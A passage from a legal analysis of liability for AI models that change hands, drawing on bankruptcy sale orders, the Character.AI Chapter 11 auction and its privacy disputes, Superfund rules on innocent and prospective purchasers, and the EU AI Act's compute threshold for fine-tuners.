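These notice rules give sellers a reason to test less. If a company knows about a hazard and can identify the people at risk, it has to write to them. For claimants it has no way of knowing about, a newspaper advertisement or a website notice is normally enough. An AI company that tested its model thoroughly before a sale would therefore have to write to more people than one that tested very little. The words "should have known" limit the advantage of testing little, but it is hard to decide what a developer should have known about a model.

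### People hurt only after the sale

Someone who has not yet been injured cannot file a claim, object at the hearing or receive a share of the price. The usual defence of free-and-clear sales, that creditors exchange their claims for a share of the cash, does not apply to them.

Courts have mostly refused to bind such people. Grumman Olson, which made truck bodies, sold its business in bankruptcy in 2003. Five years later, a FedEx driver was hurt when her truck, which had a Grumman Olson body, hit a telephone pole. She sued the buyer under New Jersey's product-line exception. In 2012, a federal judge in New York ruled that the sale order did not bar her claim, because she could not have had notice of a sale that took place years before her accident.

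The answer is different for people who had already encountered the product. In *In re Grossman's* (2010), the Third Circuit considered the claim of a woman who had bought building materials containing asbestos in 1977 and fell ill in about 2007, long after the retailer's bankruptcy. It held that her claim had existed since she was exposed, so bankruptcy could affect it if the notice and the arrangements for future victims satisfied due process. In asbestos cases, those arrangements usually include a trust fund and a lawyer who represents people not yet ill, but a quick asset sale usually has neither. The judge could require the parties to set aside part of the price, but the existing creditors would probably object.

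A sale order also does not protect a buyer from claims over the buyer's own conduct. The Second Circuit let claims over New GM's conduct go ahead, along with claims by people who had bought used cars after the sale and had no earlier connection with the old company. In 2015, New GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over its concealment from regulators of the defect in the switch, which the old company had designed.

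### Character.AI in bankruptcy court

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). The company had settled with Megan Garcia and other families in January, but it still faced private lawsuits and investigations by states and foreign regulators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

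Character.ai's search for a buyer gives some support to the argument about prices. The company approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use. Its banker said that litigation and regulatory trouble had deterred bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). But a banker who is helping to sell assets free and clear has an obvious reason to blame the lawsuits, and the company's monthly losses probably deterred bidders too.

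The company then divided its assets between two buyers. Disney, the opening bidder for the first part, offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims the company owned. The licence covers training and safety code but excludes the app, the users' data and the finished models. Rijo (2026) reported in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* that Disney also budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff, nine times what it offered the company. Creditors get none of the money Disney pays the staff. As with the licence-and-hire deals at Inflection and Windsurf, the people who understand the models may end up at a different company from the one that runs them.

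The buyer for the rest was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company its backers registered in Delaware on 13 November. Character.AI named it as an opening bidder the next day. Smirks and Pangs signed a contract on 16 November to pay $10 million for the app, brand, models and user data, and to take on some liabilities.

The contract asks a lot of the judge. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, it requires a court order that:

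- finds that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing;
- lets the chats and account data move to the buyer without anyone's further consent;
- imposes no obligations on the buyer that the buyer has not accepted.

Character.AI made promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with state attorneys general, but those promises expire at closing. The buyer made no commitment about privacy or safety afterwards.

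The finding on user interactions would protect the buyer not only from pending lawsuits but also from claims over any conversation with the chatbots before closing, including those whose harm has not yet been discovered. A person hurt by such a conversation could probably claim only against the bankrupt company's remaining money, unless, like Garcia, they had grounds to sue Google or another third party for its own conduct.

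### What the states asked for

On 14 October, two days after the petition, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this filing only reserved the right to object. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the states wanted any buyer to honour users' choices to opt out. By the end of the month they had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. The company published a standard contract for bidders on 5 November, and Rijo found none of the nine conditions in it. The contract also prevented bidders from treating state investigations as a serious change for the worse in what they were buying.

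The states objected to the auction rules in October and to both proposed sales in November. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that they opposed the Smirks and Pangs deal because the buyer would not have to delete a user's data on request. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The states argued that bankruptcy does not exempt a company from privacy law, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

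In their filing of 20 November, they also asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and any models trained on it, citing federal orders that had made other companies destroy such models. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) supports this request and wants the sale paused until the court knows how the company built its models. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model, and the company confirms in its documentation that it trains on users' conversations. Jones argues that deleting the chats would not prove they were gone from the models.

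That argument strongly supports a delay, but it less clearly supports excluding the models altogether. The app is worth little without them, so leaving them out might end the sale and shrink the fund that injured users will share. Most of the states' other demands concern how the buyer treats users from now on, so they would not help a family that wants the buyer to pay for something a chatbot did in 2025.

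### What the judge has decided

By early December, Judge Brendan Shannon had ruled on the sale process but had not approved either sale. At a hearing on 30 October, he indicated that he would overrule the objections to the auction rules, and on 4 November he signed the order setting them. Later that month he accepted Smirks and Pangs as an opening bidder, on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

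The third decision concerned a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale of personal data. The Code requires one when a company wants to sell such data in a way its privacy policy ruled out. Character.AI said its policy allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, according to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026). Its filing quoted a chatbot telling users it was a "confidential space". On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites MLex. The court later ordered an appointment, and on 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson.

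The ombudsman and the US Trustee had objected to Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but Giella reports that they dropped their objections once the company named Octave instead. That removed an obstacle to the auction but did not settle whether the sale itself should go through.

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs raised its bid to $24.7 million in cash. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the same figure. Other consideration brought the total to more than $32 million. A rival, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash plus non-cash consideration and became the backup buyer. Disney won its licence at the original $20 million. Competition more than doubled the cash price for the platform, and raising the price is the purpose of a bankruptcy auction. Nobody bid for the platform without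 protection from old claims, so it's impossible to tell how much of the price was for that protection.

One of the states' concerns did lead to a change. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said that no accounts of under-18s, or their associated data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. But the sale still includes the AI models, so anything they learned from children's chats would go to the buyer. The company also said that the buyer was committed to high safety and privacy standards, but a statement like that protects users much less than a term in the court's order would.

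The sale hearing moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. The buyer has asked for a finding of no liability for past user interactions, but the judge has not yet ruled. The company expects to close both deals around 31 December.

### The sale of 23andMe

A similar dispute about personal data arose after the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in Missouri in March 2025. In *The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets* (2025), a group of states opposed the transfer of customers' genetic information. A non-profit controlled by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki won the bidding with an offer of $305 million. It promised to follow the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, and the judge approved the sale that June. The old company, renamed Chrome Holding, stayed in bankruptcy to deal with its creditors, including victims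 of a 2023 data breach.

23andMe's buyer accepted duties to customers as part of the deal, unlike Smirks and Pangs in the contract it signed in November. The case is a useful precedent for attaching conditions to a sale, but it is less useful for models. A 23andMe customer can ask the new owner to delete a genetic file, and a former Character.AI user can ask for a chat to be deleted, but there is no simple way to remove what a model learned from that chat.

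### Harm the same model does after closing

Suppose Judge Shannon grants everything in the contract, and the new owner runs the same model the day after closing. Whether someone can sue the new owner would then depend mainly on when that person used the chatbot.

| When the person used it | When the harm appeared | Probable effect of the order on a claim against the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Only before closing | Before closing | Blocks it, if notice was adequate |
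| Only before closing | After closing | Probably blocks it, if notice was adequate |
| Before and after | After closing | Blocks the part that comes from earlier conversations |
| Only after closing | After closing | Does not block it |

The last row is the easiest case, because a new user can sue the buyer as the chatbot's current supplier, even if the flaw dates from the seller's time. The contract's wording supports this, since the finding it requires covers only the period up to closing. The user would still have to prove a defect or carelessness, but the buyer could not easily claim it was unaware of the risk. Character.AI's legal troubles were public, and a buyer that insists on protection from claims over old conversations evidently knew that those conversations might have hurt people.

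The second row depends on *Grossman's*, which concerned asbestos. A court would have to accept that talking to a chatbot is a form of exposure, and decide whether the notice was good enough. Character.AI posted the court's notice of the sale on its blog on 5 November, in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and gave 18 November as the deadline for objections. A blog post might be enough for people the company could not identify, but it would be weak notice for a user whose account the company had already flagged as at risk. Giella reports that Character.AI assigned risk scores to some users, so it may have had a list of the people with the best claim to personal notice.

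Users who talk to the chatbot both before and after the sale are the hardest case. The sale transfers adult users' characters and chat histories so that those users can continue without interruption. A man might become dependent on a chatbot over six months, three of them before the sale, and then harm himself. The new owner would blame the earlier conversations, for which it has no liability. His family would reply that the new owner had access to those conversations and still let the chatbot continue. The family seems to have the better argument, at least if the history contained clear warnings, because the new owner chose to continue the service. But a jury would have to separate the effects of conversations with the same model before and after the sale, and there may be no good way to do that.

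Claims over training data are also unsettled. If Character.AI broke the law when it collected a child's chats, it did so before the sale, so the sale order would probably stop the child's family from recovering damages from the buyer. A regulator could still argue that using the resulting model is a new violation every day. Bankruptcy courts do not normally excuse a buyer from obeying the law in future, and it would be worth including in this order the sentence governments often insist on, which preserves their powers over the property's next owner.

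A free-and-clear sale therefore removes less liability for a hosted chatbot than for a manufacturer's old products. The view is easier to defend for the chatbot because its new owner still has a good reason to look for flaws and fix them. It is harder to defend for models that the seller had already distributed to customers, because the buyer doesn't control those copies and the sale order may remove the buyer's only legal reason to care about them.

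### Companies A, B and C

Suppose A had sold its weights to B through a free-and-clear bankruptcy sale. The injured user of C's service had no contact with A before the sale and received no notice of it, so the order would probably not bind her. That helps her very little, because she had no good successor claim against B anyway. The order would not affect any claim she has over B's decision to publish the weights or over C's service.

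The order matters more in the version where B takes over A's whole business and A had installed a copy at a clinic before the sale. If the clinic, as A's customer, received proper notice, it could not recover from B the money it lost because of the flaw. A patient who first came to the clinic after the sale is in the same position as the FedEx driver, and could probably still sue B in a state with a product-line rule. A notice on A's website might bind a patient who relied on the model's advice before A's bankruptcy and fell ill later. Nobody at A had noticed the flaw, so A had no reason to write to that patient unless it should have found the flaw.

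## The view that a careful buyer should be excused

A free-and-clear order protects a buyer equally whether or not it examined what it was buying. Another view is that a buyer should escape liability for what it inherited only if it investigates properly before the purchase and behaves responsibly afterwards. The most developed example is American law on polluted land.

### Why a landowner pays for someone else's pollution

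A chemical company buried waste at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, then sold the land to the local school board for a dollar in 1953. The deed disclaimed the company's responsibility for injuries. Families had to leave the neighbourhood in 1978, and in 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as CERCLA or Superfund.

Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up such places and seek to recover the cost from the companies that produced the waste, some of those that transported it, whoever owned the land during the dumping, and whoever owns it now. Liability is strict. It is also joint and several, so the government can collect the whole bill from any one of these parties and leave that party to pursue the others.

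The government doesn't have to show that the present owner caused the contamination. A federal appeals court explained why in a 1985 case against Shore Realty, a developer that had bought a waste site on Long Island knowing what was there. If buying after the dumping had stopped were enough to avoid liability, the owners of waste sites would sell them. Holding the present owner liable is also practical, because the owner is easy to find, controls access to the site, and benefits when a clean-up makes the land more valuable.

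The 1980 Act gave owners a defence if they could prove that a third party had caused the whole problem, unless that third party had a contractual relationship with them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* (2003), this exception was meant to prevent manipulation, but because a deed of sale is arguably a contract, someone who unknowingly bought land from a polluter could lose the defence. In 1986 Congress restored the defence for "innocent landowners", meaning buyers who did not know of the contamination and had no reason to know.

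That did not help buyers who knew the land was contaminated. Old industrial sites in cities, or brownfields, stayed empty because any informed buyer faced the full clean-up bill. From 1989 EPA offered to negotiate agreements not to sue individual buyers, but it had signed only about 160 to 170 of them by 2002. That January, Congress created a general exemption for the "bona fide prospective purchaser", who may buy land knowing that it is contaminated. A buyer who meets the conditions is exempt without EPA's approval.

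Suppose a derelict site would be worth $10 million to a developer, with a one-in-ten chance of a $150 million clean-up. The expected liability is $15 million, so the developer stays away and any contamination keeps leaking. With the exemption, the developer can pay for an investigation, buy the site and stop the leak. Any large clean-up bill falls on the polluters, or on taxpayers if the polluters are gone.

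### Innocent landowners and prospective purchasers

EPA's *Common Elements and Other Landowner Liability Guidance* compares the conditions for the two protections. The main ones are:

| Condition | Innocent landowner (1986) | Prospective purchaser (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at purchase | Must not know of the contamination or have reason to know | May know |
| Before purchase | All appropriate inquiries | All appropriate inquiries |
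| New dumping after purchase | None | None |
| Ties to those responsible | No employment, agency or contractual link to the polluter, apart from a qualifying land sale | No family, corporate or financial link to any liable party, apart from the sale and its financing |
| Care after purchase | Reasonable steps, plus precautions against what others might foreseeably do | Reasonable steps |
| Authorities | Cooperation and access | Cooperation and access, answers to information requests, and all legally required notices |
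| Government claim on the land | None | Possible windfall lien |

Reasonable steps are measures to stop leaks, prevent threatened ones, and limit people's exposure to what has already escaped. They normally cost much less than a full clean-up. Bodine (2019), then EPA's head of enforcement, reasons in the memorandum *Enforcement Discretion Guidance Regarding Statutory Criteria* that Congress did not generally intend these owners to do the work that liable polluters must do. The owner has to prove that it meets every condition.

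Before 2002, a buyer who investigated and found buried drums could walk away, but had no protection under the Act if it went ahead with the purchase. Now that buyer can go ahead and be protected as a prospective purchaser, whereas under the notice rules in bankruptcy a seller can benefit from not looking. The law also discourages owners from concealing a problem when they sell, since according to Bodine, an innocent landowner who discovers contamination and sells without disclosing it may lose the defence.

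### What the buyer must investigate

EPA's rule on all appropriate inquiries took effect in November 2006. The buyer, usually through a consultant, must:

- interview past and present owners, operators and occupants;
- review historical sources, such as aerial photographs and records of past ownership;
- check government records, including any restrictions on the land's use;
- inspect the property and look at its neighbours;
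- search for clean-up liens;
- take account of any specialised knowledge the buyer has;
- compare the price with what the land would be worth if it were clean;
- gather other information that is commonly known or reasonably easy to obtain;
- consider how obvious the contamination is and how easily someone could detect it.

The price comparison is there because an unexplained discount may mean that the seller knows something.

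An environmental professional has to carry out or supervise most of this work and sign a declaration. Licensed engineers and geologists qualify with three years of relevant experience, people with a science or engineering degree need five, and people without a degree need ten. Home buyers need only an inspection and a title search, as long as neither gives them a reason to look further.

The buyer must complete the inquiry within the year before the purchase. The interviews, records check, inspection, lien search and professional's declaration must date from the final 180 days of that period. An owner who skipped the inquiry cannot correct this by doing one later.

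The rule does not require anyone to test the soil or water. A buyer can meet it with documents, interviews and a visit, though Bodine notes that samples may help the buyer decide what care the site will need afterwards. This keeps the inquiry cheap, but a buyer can follow the whole procedure and still miss something that one drill hole would have revealed.

A prospective purchaser may still owe the government up to the amount that a public clean-up adds to the land's value. EPA's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchasers* explains that the government can place a windfall lien on the property for its unrecovered costs or the increase in value due to the clean-up, whichever is less. Suppose EPA spends $5 million on a site and recovers $2 million from polluters, leaving $3 million unrecovered. If the clean-up adds $2 million to the land's value, the lien is $2 million. If it adds $4 million, the lien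 is $3 million.

### Ashley II and the open sumps

The best-known case on the 2002 protection went badly for the buyer. Ashley II of Charleston, a specialist in redeveloping brownfields, bought land in South Carolina where fertiliser plants had left lead, arsenic and acidic soil. The law firm Holland & Knight (2011) describes Ashley as a sophisticated buyer that carried out a Phase I assessment, the standard form of the inquiry, before the purchase. Ashley later sued PCS Nitrogen, the corporate successor of a company that had made fertiliser there, to recover clean-up costs. PCS replied that Ashley was liable too.

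In 2008 Ashley demolished some structures on the site, which exposed cracked concrete sumps, or collection pits, to the rain. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL), the trial judge ruled in 2010 that Ashley did not qualify for the protection and made it pay 5 per cent of the clean-up costs. One reason was that rainwater had reached hazardous substances in the sumps, so disposal had continued after the purchase. Another was that Ashley had improper ties to other liable parties, because it had promised to cover their losses and had tried to persuade EPA not to act against them.

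The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in 2013 on a narrower ground. Taft's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense Rejected By Fourth Circuit* explains that a buyer must prove all eight statutory conditions, so failing one defeats the defense. Ashley had failed to take appropriate care. The South Carolina Law Review's *PCS Nitrogen Inc. v. Ashley II of Charleston LLC* reports that Ashley's own expert conceded it should have filled the sumps a year earlier. Ashley argued that Congress had intended a gentler standard, and that developers would stop buying brownfields if they risked full liability. The court instead asked what a reasonable and prudent person in Ashley's position would have done. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

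The appeals court did not endorse the finding about improper ties. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Brownfields Decision* says this matters because some redevelopment projects depend on such promises to cover losses.

In *3000 E. Imperial v. Robertshaw Controls*, decided in December 2010, the judge held that a California buyer, by contrast, had taken reasonable steps. The buyer had emptied its underground tanks within about a month of learning that samples were contaminated, and it was already working with the state's clean-up programme. Lavender (2011), in *And Now There Are Two*, describes this and the *Ashley II* trial decision as the first two rulings on the defence, eight years after Congress created it. In 2011 a Michigan judge faulted another owner for breaking up a concrete floor and letting rain reach the soil below.

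These cases probably make the protection look weaker than it is, because a purchase where nothing goes wrong rarely reaches a judge. But they show that a good investigation does not help a buyer for long if the buyer then neglects what it found, as Ashley did with the sumps that its inquiry had identified as a concern.

### PFAS and hazards recognised after the purchase

PFOA and PFOS are long-lasting industrial chemicals, part of the PFAS family, that manufacturers have used in products such as firefighting foam. Before 2024, Superfund covered them only as "pollutants or contaminants", a category that often left the public to pay for the clean-up, according to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Designation of PFOA and PFOS as CERCLA Hazardous Substances*. EPA then listed both as hazardous substances, effective July 2024. Saul Ewing's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's CERCLA Hazardous Substance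 Designation for Two Prominent PFAS* notes that EPA had never before used its own power under Superfund to list a substance by rulemaking.

Industry groups challenged the listing. The Trump administration took seven months to decide whether to defend it and chose to do so in September 2025, according to Marten Law's *Court Upholds PFOS, PFOA Hazardous Substances Designations*. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the challenge. Williams Mullen's *EPA's PFAS Hazardous Substance Designation Survives Challenge* notes that the listing will stand unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses the decision.

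If a company bought an old airfield in 2015 that had PFOS in the ground, any consultant it hired had no duty to look for the chemical, which was not yet a hazardous substance under the Act. PFOS became one in July 2024, so the company then owned a Superfund hazard although nothing in the ground had changed. It can probably still claim protection if it made all appropriate inquiries in 2015 and has managed the site sensibly since, but it now has to take reasonable steps about the PFOS. If it skipped the inquiries because the land looked clean, it is too late to make them.

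A buyer who makes no inquiry loses protection even if an inquiry would not have found the chemical. This may seem arbitrary, but the best defence of the rule is that buyers can't tell in advance which hazards an inquiry will reveal, so the law has to give them a reason to investigate every time.

The buyer protections do not fit everyone who ends up with a hazard. Landfills and water utilities received PFAS in other people's waste and water, without buying a contaminated site. After the August ruling, these "passive receivers" will have to look to Congress for relief, according to MGM Law's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's PFOA and PFOS Hazardous Substance Designation*. An AI developer whose model learned a harmful behavior from another model's outputs would be in a similar position, because there was no purchase to investigate.

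### Applying the rules to AI models

No major AI law appears to contain a defence like this, and the idea has no well-known advocate in the debate over AI liability. Anyone applying it to models therefore has to work from the rules for land.

Superfund's protections are valuable because the default liability is so harsh. The buyer of a model in an ordinary asset purchase has little liability to excuse, except for injuries after the sale, for which it may be strictly liable as the current supplier. A legislature that wanted Superfund's approach for AI would have to make current holders liable for inherited hazards and then excuse the careful ones. If it enacted only the excuse, buyers would gain protection but have little new reason to investigate.

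Most parts of the Superfund inquiry have an obvious equivalent for AI models. The buyer could interview the engineers, trace the training data and any earlier model from which this one was made, search for lawsuits and incident reports, and ask why the price is low. It could also run the model to test it. Superfund does not require soil samples, but a rule for models should probably require tests, because questioning a chatbot costs much less than drilling for soil. How much those tests can reveal is disputed.

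AI has no established equivalent of the environmental professional, so a regulator would have to decide who was qualified. The time limits would also need to change, because an assessment of a field is still useful after 180 days, but a seller can retrain a model in a week. The inquiry should apply to the exact weights that change hands, and the buyer could confirm that nobody had altered them by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

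Two other Superfund rules would also work well for AI models. Home buyers can make a less thorough inquiry, which suggests that a hobbyist who downloads a model should have to check less than a company that plans to offer it to millions of people. And when Congress tightened the inquiry standard in 2002, it let owners who had bought before 31 May 1997 meet a less detailed one. A company that acquired a model in 2026 should likewise have to meet the testing standards of 2026, not ones that researchers develop later.

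Smirks and Pangs, Character.AI's winning bidder, could hardly qualify as an innocent buyer, because the lawsuits were public. It would need the protection for buyers who know about a hazard, which lasts only as long as the buyer keeps taking care. Its November contract does not commit it to taking that care.

But it is less clear that the law should encourage anyone to buy a dangerous model. Switching off the server stops an abandoned chatbot from harming anyone, while an abandoned factory goes on leaking until someone cleans it up. The brownfields argument is strongest where a model can't be switched off or where switching it off would do harm. For example, hospitals might depend on a failed company's model, or customers might have copies that need corrections from a new owner.

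After the purchase, reasonable steps might include correcting the model, adding a filter, withdrawing a feature or warning users. The *Ashley II* standard seems to suit AI well. A company that learns of a flaw and leaves it in place for a year is much like the buyer that left the sumps open. For a hosted chatbot, even a month might be too long.

Fine-tuning resembles construction on contaminated ground. Bodine advises EPA staff to be lenient when an owner spreads some contamination during sensible excavation and then manages it. She would not extend this leniency to an owner who unreasonably breaks the protective cap that keeps rain out of polluted soil. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by new tests looks like sensible excavation, while removing the original developer's safety training to make a chatbot more entertaining looks more like breaking the cap.

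The ban on new disposal is the hardest condition to apply to AI. Courts disagree about whether it covers pollution that moves on its own. The Fourth Circuit held in 1992 that a leak from underground tanks was disposal, while three other federal appeals courts have held that the slow spread of chemicals through soil is not. A chatbot gives harmful answers only because its owner keeps it running, so it is hard to call the harm passive. Taken literally, the ban could end the new owner's protection the first time the chatbot harmed someone. A workable rule would treat harmful answers as leaks the owner has to manage, and remove the protection if the owner knew or should have known of them and did too little.

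The condition about ties to the seller would stop founders from moving a model to a new company and presenting that company as a careful buyer. EPA generally tolerates the indemnities that buyers and sellers agree to in a normal sale, and an AI rule could do the same. The rule also should not treat hiring the seller's ordinary engineers as a disqualifying tie, since they are the most likely to know about flaws. Under the successor tests in New York and Michigan, hiring them makes a buyer look more like the seller, which gives a cautious buyer a reason not to hire them.

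Cooperation would mean giving authorities access to the model and its logs, keeping the seller's records, and reporting serious incidents. EPA also writes prospective buyers "comfort letters" describing what the agency knows about a site and sometimes suggesting reasonable steps. These letters do not bind a court, but similar ones would help the buyer of an unfamiliar model. They would require a regulator with files on individual models and staff to answer questions about them.

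### Land stays where it is

The main objection to the comparison is that weights, unlike land, can be copied. A polluted site has one location and usually one registered owner, and a fence around it protects people nearby. A model may be on thousands of computers. A company that fixes its own copy leaves the others as dangerous as before, and the seller may have kept one. Restrictions on land can also bind later owners through public land records, but there is no register of who has downloaded a model.

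Pollution spreads too, through groundwater, and Superfund separately protects neighbours whose land it reaches. They must take reasonable steps on their own property, but they generally do not have to investigate or treat the groundwater. A rule for AI could similarly make each holder responsible only for its own copy and for the people who use it.

Many commercial models also stay on their owner's servers, and correcting them there is far quicker than cleaning up contaminated soil, which can take decades.

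Neither reply works well for open release. Publication is a choice, so the law could treat it as new disposal and withhold protection from a buyer that published without adequate checks. But once the weights are public, even the most careful buyer can do little more than issue a warning and a corrected version. The buyer would then have to do very little to meet the condition of continuing care, which decided *Ashley II*.

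Who makes the claim may be a more important difference. Superfund mostly concerns cleanup costs. It does not compensate people made ill by the pollution. They normally have to sue under state law, and Bodine's memorandum expressly does not address what owners may owe under state law. If chemicals from a protected buyer's land poison a neighbour, the federal protection does not defeat the neighbour's state claim.

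For AI, injuries to users are the main concern. Excusing a careful buyer from claims for those injuries would go much further than Superfund does. It would nearly replace strict liability with negligence, since a buyer that has investigated thoroughly and acted promptly is seldom negligent. The rule would still differ from negligence because the buyer would have to prove that it took care, instead of the injured person having to prove that it did not, and because a published checklist would tell the buyer what to do before the purchase. Reversing the burden of proof would help injured people considerably, because the buyer has the test results and the logs, but it would not help anyone injured by a flaw that a careful buyer had missed.

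### Companies A, B and C

Company B bought the model while A was still in business, so it could have interviewed A's engineers and asked for their complaints file. If B simply accepted the test records listed in the contract, its inquiry was probably inadequate, and nothing it did after the purchase could change that.

Suppose instead that B asked all the right questions and found nothing. B would then be like an innocent landowner, at least until it published the weights. Publishing them would end B's protection under a strict ban on new disposal, but B might keep it under a more lenient rule if it had tested the model for public release, passed on A's test records, and warned people as soon as the flaw surfaced.

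Company C could not interview anyone at A. An appropriate inquiry for C might be to read B's documentation, search for reported problems, and test the model for its intended use before and after fine-tuning. If C did all this and then corrected the model promptly after the injury, C would be excused.

The injured user would then have no one to sue, because A is gone and both B and C were careful. If C had downloaded the model and launched its service without any checks, she could recover in full for the same injury, yet she had no way of knowing whether C had checked the model. The view protects later users better. If C leaves the flaw in place for a year after the first injury, it loses its protection, as Ashley did, and anyone hurt in the meantime can claim against it.

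## The view that whoever changes a model should answer for it

On this view, responsibility for a model should pass to whoever fine-tunes it, but not to a buyer who runs it exactly as it arrived. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, and the modifier chose the new training data and usually knows what the new version is for. The EU's AI Act and a few American laws and bills partly follow this view.

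The 2024 Act puts most duties on the provider, which is the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A system is the product people use, and a model is the trained network inside it. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as hiring software and medical devices. A company that builds a hiring tool on a fine-tuned model may have to check both sets of rules.

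### The one-third threshold

The Act does not settle who must comply after someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission answered this question on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, a downstream modifier, meaning a party that changes a model someone else trained, becomes a provider only if the change is significant. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the core test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

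Those qualities are hard to measure, so the guidelines use compute as an indicator. A modifier normally counts as a provider if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Company C's 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning is 1 per cent of what Company A used, so C would have to do about 33 times as much to reach the threshold.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces it. For most models, that number is one-third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. For models with systemic risk, it is one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes a model is among the most capable.

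| What the modifier knows about the original | Line for becoming a provider | 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3% |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 30% |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3% |

The first two rows could describe the same model before and after its developer closed down and lost its records. A company that fine-tuned it with 5 × 10²² FLOP would be a provider only after the records were lost. This should be rare, since anyone who knows a model's size and roughly how much data it was trained on can estimate its training compute.

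The European Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. It also reasoned that the original developer of a model with systemic risk could not foresee how such a large change would affect that risk. It accepts that few modifications are this large today and may revise the rule as the technology develops. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

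Compute is easy to count, but it measures how much work the modifier did rather than how dangerous the result is, and small changes can have large effects. The rule also seems to consider each modifier separately. Four unrelated companies could each add 30 per cent of the original compute, one after another. Together they would have done more training than the original developer, yet none of them would count as a provider.

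An earlier draft dealt with part of this problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, it would also have made a modifier a provider if the modification took the combined compute past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines appear to have dropped that trigger. A company could therefore add 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴, and take the total past the systemic-risk level, without becoming a provider, because the addition is only 31 per cent of the original compute.

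Measuring what changed would be more direct. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing a model's abilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after the change. They also consider proxies such as compute and the amount of data. Comparing behaviour fits the legal test better, but a modifier would learn whether it was a provider only after making the change, whereas it can estimate compute before it starts.

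Fine-tuning through a developer's own servers raises another problem, because the customer supplies the data but never holds the weights. The Commission treats control of the weights as potentially important in deciding who made the change, so the developer might count as the modifier of its own model even though the customer chose what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### What a modifier then has to do

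A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. Its duties are heavier if the original model had systemic risk.

| Duty | No systemic risk | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical records for the authorities, and information for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless released under a free and open licence | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
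| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes, unless released under a free and open licence | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No | Yes |
| Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

Only the last two rows are likely to make much difference for a latent hazard. A company that modifies an ordinary model has to describe its own changes, but the general-purpose rules don't require it to test for flaws that were already there. Even a company that doubled a model's training could meet these duties without finding out that the original gave dangerous medical advice.

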